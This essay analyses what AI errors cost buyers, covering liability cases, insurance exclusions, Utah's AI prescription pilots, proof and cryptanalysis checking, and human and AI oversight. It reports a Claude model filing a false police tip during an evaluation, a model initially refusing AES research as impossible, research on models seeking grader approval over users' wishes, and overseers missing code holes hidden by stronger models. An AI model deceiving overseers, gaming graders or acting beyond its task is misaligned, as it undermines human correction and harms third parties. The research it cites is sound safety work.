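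A judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over a brief with false citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A company that pays for a professional's signature may therefore get someone who is accountable for the work but hasn't reviewed it.

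Customers can also bear the loss, at least at first. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Many customers wouldn't bring a claim over such a small sum, so they would bear the loss themselves.

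The Deloitte report with nonexistent references was a larger job, under an Australian government contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment. The refund covers only part of the loss, since officials also had to deal with the faulty report and Deloitte had to correct it.

In July 2026, an AI model's error reached people who had not asked for any AI work. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic may have found the error sooner than that.

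The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar incidents as minimal. If a detective had spent 20 hours on the tip at $60 an hour (invented figures), the police would have lost $1,200 that Anthropic's cost per task would not have included.

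The lawyers, the airline and the consultancy all paid for mistakes in work they had passed on to others. The companies that made the models paid nothing in those cases, partly because standard software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a company buys 1,000 contract summaries a year at $3 each, and one of them causes a $50,000 loss. Under the cap, the company could recover at most $3,000 from the vendor. It might recover the rest from an outside lawyer who had approved the summary, or from the lawyer's insurer, but it would normally bear the loss itself if one of its own employees had approved it.

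These cases show how large a loss can be but not how often one happens. If one AI-assisted court filing in 1,000 led to a $39,000 order, the expected cost would be $39 per filing. If one in 100,000 did, it would be 39 cents. Nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that went well or the ones with errors that nobody noticed, and published cases leave out disputes settled quietly. Lawyers also made citation mistakes before they had AI.

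### How large a loss cancels the saving

An error rate from another source can fill the gap. The graders' severity ratings for GDPval imply that about 1.8% of GPT-5's outputs were catastrophic. If a company used every output without review, and only the catastrophes cost it anything, AI would be more expensive than the professional when

M + 0.018L > H

With M at $0.76 and H at $361, this happens when the average catastrophe costs more than about $20,000. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't estimate L, so every loss figure in the table below is illustrative. The two columns with review assume that the reviewer catches 80% of catastrophes, so that uncaught ones occur in 0.36% of tasks. The reviewer accepts anything usable in the first column, but only work that beats the professional's in the second. A person redoes whatever the reviewer rejects.

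| Average loss per catastrophe | AI, no review | AI, reviewer accepts usable work | AI, reviewer accepts only better work | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $19 | $155 | $311 | $361 |
| $10,000 | $181 | $187 | $343 | $361 |
| $20,000 | $361 | $223 | $379 | $361 |
| $50,000 | $901 | $331 | $487 | $361 |
| $100,000 | $1,801 | $511 | $667 | $361 |

Without review, the expected loss from catastrophes alone equals the professional's fee when each catastrophe costs about $20,000. With review, the two are equal when each catastrophe costs about $100,000. But review and rework also cost money, so a company whose reviewers accept usable work saves money over paying the professional only if a catastrophe costs less than about $58,000. If a catastrophe costs less than about $10,400, the company saves more by skipping the review.

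The first column slightly understates the cost of unreviewed work. By the same ratings, about another 16% of outputs were unfit for use. If the company had to pay a professional to redo them, the average cost would rise by about $57 per task, and the $20,000 threshold would fall to about $17,000.

The figures in the professional's column are also too low, because professionals occasionally fail catastrophically. If they did so on 0.5% of tasks, the threshold for unreviewed AI would rise from $20,000 to about $28,000. Newer models fail less often. At a loss rate of 15%, with failures as severe as GPT-5's, the threshold would be about $80,000, but nobody has published severity ratings for the newer models' failures.

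The graders' definition of a catastrophe covered both physical harm and insulting a customer, which might require only an apology. The average loss could therefore depend on a few very large ones. If 99 catastrophes in 100 cost $1,000 each and the other cost $2 million, the average would be about $21,000, and using GPT-5's work unreviewed would therefore cost more than hiring professionals.

A company with 1,000 such tasks a year would have about 18 catastrophes annually, but it would suffer the $2 million loss only about once every five or six years. In a typical year it would record losses of about $18 per task, and the AI would look like an excellent bargain. The company could easily go several years without learning that its comparison was wrong.

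### What insurers will cover

A professional's fee usually helps pay for insurance against their mistakes. If an insurer sold the same protection for AI, a buyer could add the premium to M as a rough market estimate of eL. For most of the time that companies have used AI, insurers charged no separate premium for it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary policies covered AI losses because they did not exclude them, an arrangement coverage lawyers call "silent AI".

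Insurers have started to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes two narrower forms. One excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The other excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

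General liability insurance normally wouldn't pay for the missed deadline in the contract example anyway, because that loss is purely financial. It might pay if a model wrote a wrong instruction in a machine's manual and someone lost a finger. Professional liability policies, also called errors and omissions insurance, cover financial losses from bad advice. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too.

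It is still unclear how many companies have lost cover. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, has seen more insurers file with state regulators for permission to use the three forms. But insurers that get permission to use the forms may not use them, and McMullin expects actual use to become clear as policies come up for renewal.

Lyons says insurers struggle to price the risk because they have little history of AI losses and because one fault can cause thousands of claims at once. For example, a badly calibrated inspection system on a production line can pass a whole run of defective goods. The possibility of so many simultaneous claims can make a premium much higher than the average loss.

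Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 AI loss in any year. It expects claims of $1 million a year, or $1,000 per company. If the losses are independent, total claims will exceed $2 million in fewer than one year in 100. If every company uses the same model and a fault hits them all together, the expected claims are the same, but they come as a single $100 million bill about once a century. If holding reserves costs 8% a year, a $2 million reserve adds $160 to each company's premium, while a $100 million reserve adds $8,000.

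These numbers are invented, but they show why an insurer might exclude AI from coverage even if AI made fewer mistakes than people. An exclusion is weak evidence about the average error. It also leaves eL with the buyer, which must hold its own reserve or risk a loss it can't afford.

Exclusions create a further cost when their wording leads to disputes. An engineer might ask a model for a design, change half of it and have two colleagues test it. If the part later fails and injures someone, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. Lyons expects disputes over how far the new exclusions reach. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. A think tank found the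 market split and warned that policies which don't mention AI could also leave claims in dispute, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state explicitly that their commercial policies cover AI, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions. Specialist AI policies also exist, but Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies "haven't bought AI-specific policies". Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in the market growing.

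A specialist policy or warranty may also cover less than a buyer expects. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did initially. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the policy can pay for losses from the decline, but the buyer still bears losses from the original 5% of wrong answers. The premium therefore reflects the risk of deterioration, and adding it to M would still leave out most of the expected loss from a model that works as promised.

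### Paying only for results

Some vendors charge for successful work instead of tokens. In 2025 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charged $0.99 for each customer query that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. Because the vendor pays for failed attempts, $0.99 is a better figure than the token bill to compare with a human cost.

The buyer still pays people to handle the failures. Suppose an employee costs $6 per query and the agent resolves 60% of queries. The average cost per query is then

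0.6 × $0.99 + 0.4 × $6 = $2.99

The company saves 50%, while a comparison of $0.99 with $6 suggests 84%.

The vendor's definition of success also matters. Intercom counted a query as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help. Under that rule, the conversation that misled Air Canada's customer could have counted as resolved. The customer was awarded about US$600. At $0.99 per resolved query, one such award for every 600 or so resolved queries would cost a company as much as the service itself. The vendor would still keep its fee for each of those queries unless the contract said otherwise.

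Payment by result therefore shows roughly what it costs a vendor to produce an answer that the customer doesn't immediately reject, but not what wrong answers cost. A price that included eL would come with a promise to compensate the buyer for errors discovered months later, and the vendor would then face the same problem of simultaneous claims as an insurer.

### Utah's prescription pilots

A company can normally choose how much of an AI's work to check, but in some work the law or a regulator decides. The cost of review then depends on the rule as well as on the model. Utah, for example, has allowed two companies to let AI issue prescriptions under supervision that loosens in stages.

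In October 2026, Nolla Health announced an acne treatment service in which AI can issue a first prescription without an office visit. Patients spend 10 to 15 minutes answering questions and scanning their faces. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how much checking each stage requires. The costs in the table below are illustrative. They assume that a physician costs $120 an hour and spends five minutes on each review, and that 5% of later cases involve a side effect or escalation to a physician.

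| Stage | Required checking | Review cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | $20.00 |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | $10.00 |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | $1.50 |

Nolla's introductory price is $4.99 a month. On these assumptions, reviewing one patient's prescription would cost four months of fees in the first stage and about nine days' worth in the last. The company would have spent $6,000 on reviews by the 500th patient, or $12 per patient, and the average would fall to about $2 by the 10,000th. Patients can also message a physician at any time for no extra charge. If one in ten did so each month and each message took the physician five minutes, that would add $1 per patient per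 month, which is most of the cost of a last-stage review.

The saving comes from doing fewer reviews, since each one costs as much as before. In the second stage, a patient may use a medicine for up to a week before a physician looks at the case, and in the third most prescriptions never get a review. Moving from the first stage to the third saves $18.50 per patient but lets through prescriptions that physicians would have rejected. If those make up 5% of the total, the change is worthwhile only if they cost less than about $370 each on average. That seems plausible for acne, which Nolla chose partly because it considers the treatment low-risk, but much less so for heart medicine.

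To move on to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The patient numbers are small for such decisions. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 89%. If 500 patients had no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. This is partly why the continued sampling in the third stage is useful, although sampling only 10% is a slow way to find rare problems.

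In Utah's earlier pilot, a system made by Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs since January 2026. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, each renewal costs the patient $4. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and random checks cover about 10% after that. At $10 per review, the first 250 cost $2,500 per class. A class that few patients use might take years to reach 250, so the cost of checking will fall much faster for widely used classes.

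In the first five months of the Utah pilot, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, and counting approval by either one raises the acceptance rate to 97%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review.

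These figures allow an estimate of what supervision would cost once random checks replace full review. Out of 100 requests, physicians would handle the 28 that the system escalates and check about seven of the 72 renewals. If each of these 35 cases cost $10, supervision would average about $3.50 per request, close to the $4 charge. Escalated requests account for four-fifths of that cost, so checking even fewer renewals would save little.

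Fewer escalations would reduce the cost more. Physicians considered 31% of escalations overly cautious, or about nine of every 100 requests. Avoiding those would reduce the cost to roughly $2.65, but a system that escalates less may also miss more patients who need a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Utah's AI office called the caution appropriate for a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

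The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension in April. Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions, and that patients who renew without this may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". If so, the 91% agreement rate could leave out the main risk, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human review. The dispute is partly about the baseline, since the board compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at each renewal. The case for AI is stronger if busy physicians often approve routine renewals without doing so.

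Less supervision also makes it more important to know who pays when something goes wrong. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the Doctronic contract unclear about the company's accountability for injured patients. The acne contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is more explicit. It makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and bars the company from using its user terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs, whereas ordinary software terms usually do limit the vendor's liability.

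A clause like that brings more of L into the vendor's own costs and gives the vendor a reason to keep paying for checks that the state no longer requires. But an injured patient can collect only what the company and its insurer can pay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists an insurance policy among the documents applicants submit, so the state can at least see whether the policy excludes AI.

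## Checking costs when work is hard to evaluate

Utah can relax its supervision in stages because a physician can look at a prescription and say whether they agree with it. Other work can be much easier or much harder to check, and how hard a task is to do is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for years, and a computer could confirm some of the proofs line by line. In a user study published the same year, people used an AI agent to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

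The cost of review, R, depends on how people can check whether a result is right. Sometimes a machine can test it, sometimes an expert has to judge it, and sometimes nobody can know for years.

### Work that a machine can test

HAWK is a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage.

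Checking the attack cost far less than finding it. HAWK's designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and the attack breaks it in a few hours. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. R is therefore a few hours of computing, however long the attack took to find. A faulty attack wouldn't produce a working key, so the chance of an undetected error, e, is close to zero, which keeps the expected loss, e × L, small.

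However, the test covers only the weakened version, because the attack would take too long to run against the larger HAWK-512. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512's remaining strength at no more than 108 bits, against an intended 128, and speculatively at as little as 81. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 134 million, and only expert analysis can narrow that range.

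Decompilation, which means reconstructing a program's source code from the finished product, is another task whose results are easy to check, because the rebuilt code can be compared with the original. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes using AI agents for three months to decompile the shooting game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the rebuilt functions match the original byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes AI's sudden success with old software partly to the existence of an answer to compare with. A function that doesn't match may still behave correctly, but confirming that requires another kind of check.

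Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for one of its smaller models, and at that price 500 billion tokens would cost $375,000. The developers may have paid much less, since providers discount text that a model rereads. When a check costs almost nothing, it makes sense to buy many attempts and keep the ones that pass. Inference then makes up most of the cost, so comparing it with a programmer's wage is close to sound.

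People still had problems that the test didn't remove. Heumann had to take down two earlier posts about the project and blamed "corporate America", and comparing bytes can't detect a legal problem. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a community site for decompilation closed in October 2026 because AI had made the work too easy. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports a complaint about a wave of low-effort AI submissions.

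### What a proof checker leaves open

Mathematics has the most thorough mechanical test. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on yes-or-no questions about random data. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, accepted it.

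In 2019, two human mathematicians, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, announced a proof of the same conjecture. Aaronson had already written a post about it, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, when they retracted the proof because another mathematician had found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Human readers had to find that flaw, whereas Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow.

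Lean also makes R almost independent of a proof's length. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November 2026 runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need almost ten working years to read it. Because Lean checks the proof, a person needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

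That short reading is essential because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Roughly, an unbroken curve over a closed stretch has a highest point. One faulty translation omits the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the statement false and therefore unprovable. Another says only that for every point there is one at least as high, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of this because every point is as high as itself.

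In the same paper's pilot study, 19% of the statements that a leading AI translator produced from graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the originals. Human-made collections have similar faults. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a popular test set were impossible to solve as written, because of slips such as a missing bracket. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous than unprovable ones, because they can be proved, so there is no run of failed attempts to draw attention to the error.

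If an AI's only goal is a proof that Lean accepts, it has an incentive to make the formal statement too weak. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for the model that list a wrong or empty statement as the "#1 failure mode" and direct it to leave a gap in the proof rather than weaken the claim. One commenter on the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought that a wrongly coded statement was a more likely source of invalid results than a bug in Lean. Another suspected that an unchecked swarm of AI agents could find such a bug and exploit it.

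Suppose a company has AI translate 100 statements about its software into Lean and prove them, and 19 of the translations are wrong. An expert who spends half an hour checking each statement at $150 an hour costs $7,500, so R is $75 per statement. If the expert catches 80% of the faulty translations, about four remain, and e is about 4%. Relying on Lean alone would bring R near zero but leave e at up to 19%. L can also grow with time, because later proofs may build on a theorem whose mistranslation nobody has noticed.

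A famous conjecture gets much more attention than that. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, believes the new proof without having understood it because Lean has certified it and experts have gone through it and understood it. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August of that year read the proof and wrote a more accessible account.

The experts' reading also produces an understanding of the proof, which a Lean certificate does not provide. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that some had Lean certificates but that apparently almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. One specialist who read the proof of a conjecture she had worked on for years complained, "So much unclear and doesn't make sense". Lean and a careful reading of the statement are enough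 for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the ideas elsewhere also has to pay for the experts' reading.

Mechanical tests used to take a lot of labour. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* says that big formal proofs once took teams of volunteers, and one reader of the post mentions formal proofs about 1,000 times as long as ordinary ones. AI now writes the Lean code. In such cases it reduces R as well as the cost of the work, and machines may become able to test tasks that once needed an expert's judgement.

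### Work that an expert has to judge

Anthropic's other cryptographic result had no such test. Mythos found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which also cost roughly $100,000. Nobody can run this attack, because it needs 2⁸⁹ operations and the attacker must first persuade the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Anthropic reports that the model took a week to find the attack and that two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

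If each researcher worked 160 hours at $150 an hour (invented figures), the check cost $48,000, almost half as much as the inference. The same sum would buy very little extra certainty about the HAWK attack. The researchers weren't cryptographers, so a specialist would probably have been quicker but charged more per hour. Some doubt remains after the check. Green says it isn't clear how real the speed-up is, because it exists only on paper, and that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real.

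The table shows how R affects savings for one task at three levels of difficulty. In this example, a person charges $4,000 and the model costs $40. As the GDPval figures showed, the saving can't exceed H/R when an expert reviews every output, even if inference is free and the work is perfect. The last column leaves out undetected errors and overheads.

| Review cost | Largest possible saving | Acceptance rate needed to break even | Cost per task at 85% acceptance |
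|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of H ($200) | 20 times | 6% | $840 |
| 25% of H ($1,000) | 4 times | 26% | $1,640 |
| 80% of H ($3,200) | 1.25 times | 81% | $3,840 |

The inference ratio is 100 to 1 in every row. At an acceptance rate of 85%, the buyer saves 79% when review costs 5% of H, but only 4% when it costs 80% of H. The time graders spent in GDPval corresponds roughly to the review cost in the middle row.

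The bottom row looks better for AI if the human's work needs the same review. Using a person then costs $7,200, while using the model costs $4,320, a saving of 40%. The model's figure includes reviewing the tasks that a person redoes. Expensive review therefore rules out large savings mainly when the buyer would have accepted the person's work without checking it.

### How well people check agents

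A buyer who pays for review also needs to know how many errors it catches. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested this in three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and keeps a record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

Participants in the initial study ran three tasks at once and supervised the agent as it worked. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In the faulty pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items but the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log.

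In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

The researchers then tried three summaries of the agent's work. Participants saw finished answers and had to decide whether they were correct.

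| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The list gave the best results but took the longest. Each summary came with different tasks, so the questions may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price, and the flowchart shows little besides the process.

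For the last study, the researchers built a new display that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the original display. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original.

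The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting right answers. Participants who accepted wrong answers were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

If the detection rate in the contract example were 54% instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged, undetected errors would rise from 6% to 14% of summaries, and the full cost would rise from $240 to $294. That is still less than the lawyer's $400, but the lawyer would become cheaper once an error costs about $1,900, instead of $5,000.

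These studies are too small to give a reliable detection rate, and the participants weren't experts in the tasks. In the last study they had a soft limit of five minutes, and a lawyer with an hour might do much better. On the other hand, participants knew their job was to find errors, and many redid the task in the browser. Several said they wouldn't go to that effort in everyday life.

### Whether checking wears out the checker

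Using AI for a long time may make people worse at reviewing its work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent keeps asking for approval, and the user, busy trying to get a job done, stops reading the requests closely. The record of the agent's work is too long and changes too fast to follow. The user also gets less practice at the task and gradually loses the skill needed to notice when something is wrong.

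The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals can become part of the human feedback used to train models.

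This position paper reviews other people's research, much of it on older automation or chatbots. It gives no rate at which people get worse at reviewing agents' work, so nobody can yet quantify the loss. Better models could also offset it. If a reviewer's detection rate fell from 80% to 60% while the share of wrong drafts fell from 30% to 10%, the share of drafts with undetected errors would fall from 6% to 4%. If the drafts didn't improve, that share would double to 12%.

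Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing deliberately at important decisions, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep up their own skills. These measures all take time, which adds to R or to standing costs. A company that skips them may be saving money now by using up expertise it paid for earlier.

### Work that only time settles

An attack on HAWK is easy to test, but nobody can run a program to show that no attack exists. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years before Mythos found the weakness. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

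R is hard to define for such work because further review can always find something new. Two years of expert review provide evidence that a flaw is hard to find, but the reviewers have to stop at some point. The error rate e is unknown when the work goes into use. A designer's earlier schemes give some indication of it, but only if they are old enough for their flaws to have emerged.

L depends on when the flaw is found. HAWK wasn't in use, so no one had to replace any software. Suppose a similar scheme went into 10 million new devices a year, and replacing it cost $2 per device. A flaw found before launch would cost almost nothing to fix, and one found after five years would cost $100 million. If an AI system designed the scheme for $100,000, you could tell very little from that price about whether it was a bargain.

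Human designers, including those of HAWK and SIKE, have the same problem. The comparison therefore depends on the difference between human and AI error rates, which nobody can measure until enough AI designs have been in use for years. By then the models that produced them will be long out of date. This is why the feedback latency in Catalini and colleagues' theory of verification matters in practice.

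Experts partly get around the delay by using faster substitutes. Cryptographers attack a version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds because the full cipher is too strong, and the results help them estimate its safety margin. A substitute like this can give an early warning, but it doesn't settle whether the full cipher is secure. Full AES has withstood every attack since 2001, although attacks on the 7-round version have existed for years.

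AI can also find flaws sooner. Mythos found one in 60 hours that two years of human review had missed. If a designer can buy a serious attempt to break a new scheme for $100,000, some mistakes that used to take years to find will be found before anyone depends on the scheme. Failing to find a flaw is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model may not have tried hard enough. Claude, for example, initially refused to work on AES because it considered progress impossible.

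### AI that checks AI

If AI can find flaws in ciphers, it may also be able to check contracts, code and research for a small fraction of what an expert charges. Aumasson expects language models to find errors in published security proofs. A cheap, reliable checker would move a task from the bottom row of the $4,000 table to the top row. That would help the buyer far more than any fall in token prices.

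Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise a more capable system. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges got 76%, compared with 48%. A program checked that the debaters' quotations from the stories were genuine, so part of the checking was automated.

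Results are much worse when the stronger model is trying to deceive. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues fitted curves to how well models of different abilities did in four games between an overseer and an opponent, then calculated how often a chain of models, each checking a somewhat stronger one, would succeed. The strongest model was 400 Elo points above the weakest, a gap at which the stronger side in chess wins about ten times as often as it loses. The calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, but only 10.0% when the opponent hid a security hole in code.

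Most AI drafts contain unintentional mistakes rather than deliberately hidden ones, so those percentages are probably too pessimistic for ordinary office work. A more common danger in that work is that models share blind spots. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

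The correlation can determine whether AI checkers are good enough to replace a person. In an invented example that ignores false alarms, the model does 100 of the $4,000 tasks and gets 15 wrong. A human reviewer charges $1,000 per task and catches 80% of the errors, while an AI checker costs $20 per task and catches 60%.

| Checker | Review cost | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | $100,000 | 3.0 |
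| One AI checker | $2,000 | 6.0 |
| Two AI checkers with independent errors | $4,000 | 2.4 |
| Two AI checkers with shared blind spots | $4,000 | 4.8 |

If the AI checkers' errors are independent, two of them are cheaper and better than the human. In the last row, they share blind spots, so the second checker catches only 20% of what the first one missed. The human then catches 1.8 more errors than the two checkers, for an extra $96,000 of review and about $7,000 of rework, and is worth paying for only when an undetected error costs more than about $57,000. The AI checkers would still be the better buy for many tasks, but not for a bridge design or a drug dose.

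A second AI can also help by disagreeing with the first. During the work on HAWK, one of Claude's agents dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. But the HAWK agents had a definite test that could settle the disagreement. Without such a test, two models may agree because they are both right or because they made the same mistake.

AI checkers can also be as careless as people, as Lijo's experiment with financial briefs showed. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval was less reliable when grading work by OpenAI's stronger models. This is a particular problem for a company that wants a cheap grader to approve the newest model's output.

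### Learning to please the grader

A checker can also become less useful when developers use it to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader misses a certain kind of mistake, training doesn't discourage it, and may encourage it if the mistake makes an answer look better.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for signs that training makes models seek the grader's approval. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then checked which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

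The researchers created the conflict in the experiment, so it doesn't show how often this problem makes a commercial model's answers worse. But it gives some reason not to treat a rising acceptance rate as proof of better work. Suppose 30 of 100 contract summaries are wrong, and the grader catches 24. Further training corrects 10 of those 24 and makes another 10 look right without correcting them.

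| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong and rejected | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong and accepted | 6 | 16 |
| Acceptance rate | 76% | 96% |

The model has improved, because 80 summaries are now correct, up from 70. But the acceptance rate has risen by 20 points, twice as much as accuracy, and more than twice as many errors go undetected. Each undetected error costs $1,000 in the contract example, so the extra errors add an average of $100 per summary, while the company saves only $60 per summary in rework. The full cost therefore rises by $40 per summary, even though every figure the company routinely collects has improved.

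A company can reduce the risk by checking the work with something that played no part in the training, such as a person or a test that the developer has never seen. A mechanical test also helps only to the extent that it covers the whole goal. Rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts a proof encourages it to prove a weaker theorem, just as lenient human grading encourages it to write a vague summary.

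### What a low rejection rate means

Companies often check a model's work less as they gain experience with it. But two very different situations can lead reviewers to send back only 2% of the work, so that figure alone may not be a good reason to stop paying for most of the reviews.

| | Good model, careful reviewer | Poor model, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 2.5% | 20% |
| Share of them that the reviewer catches | 80% | 10% |
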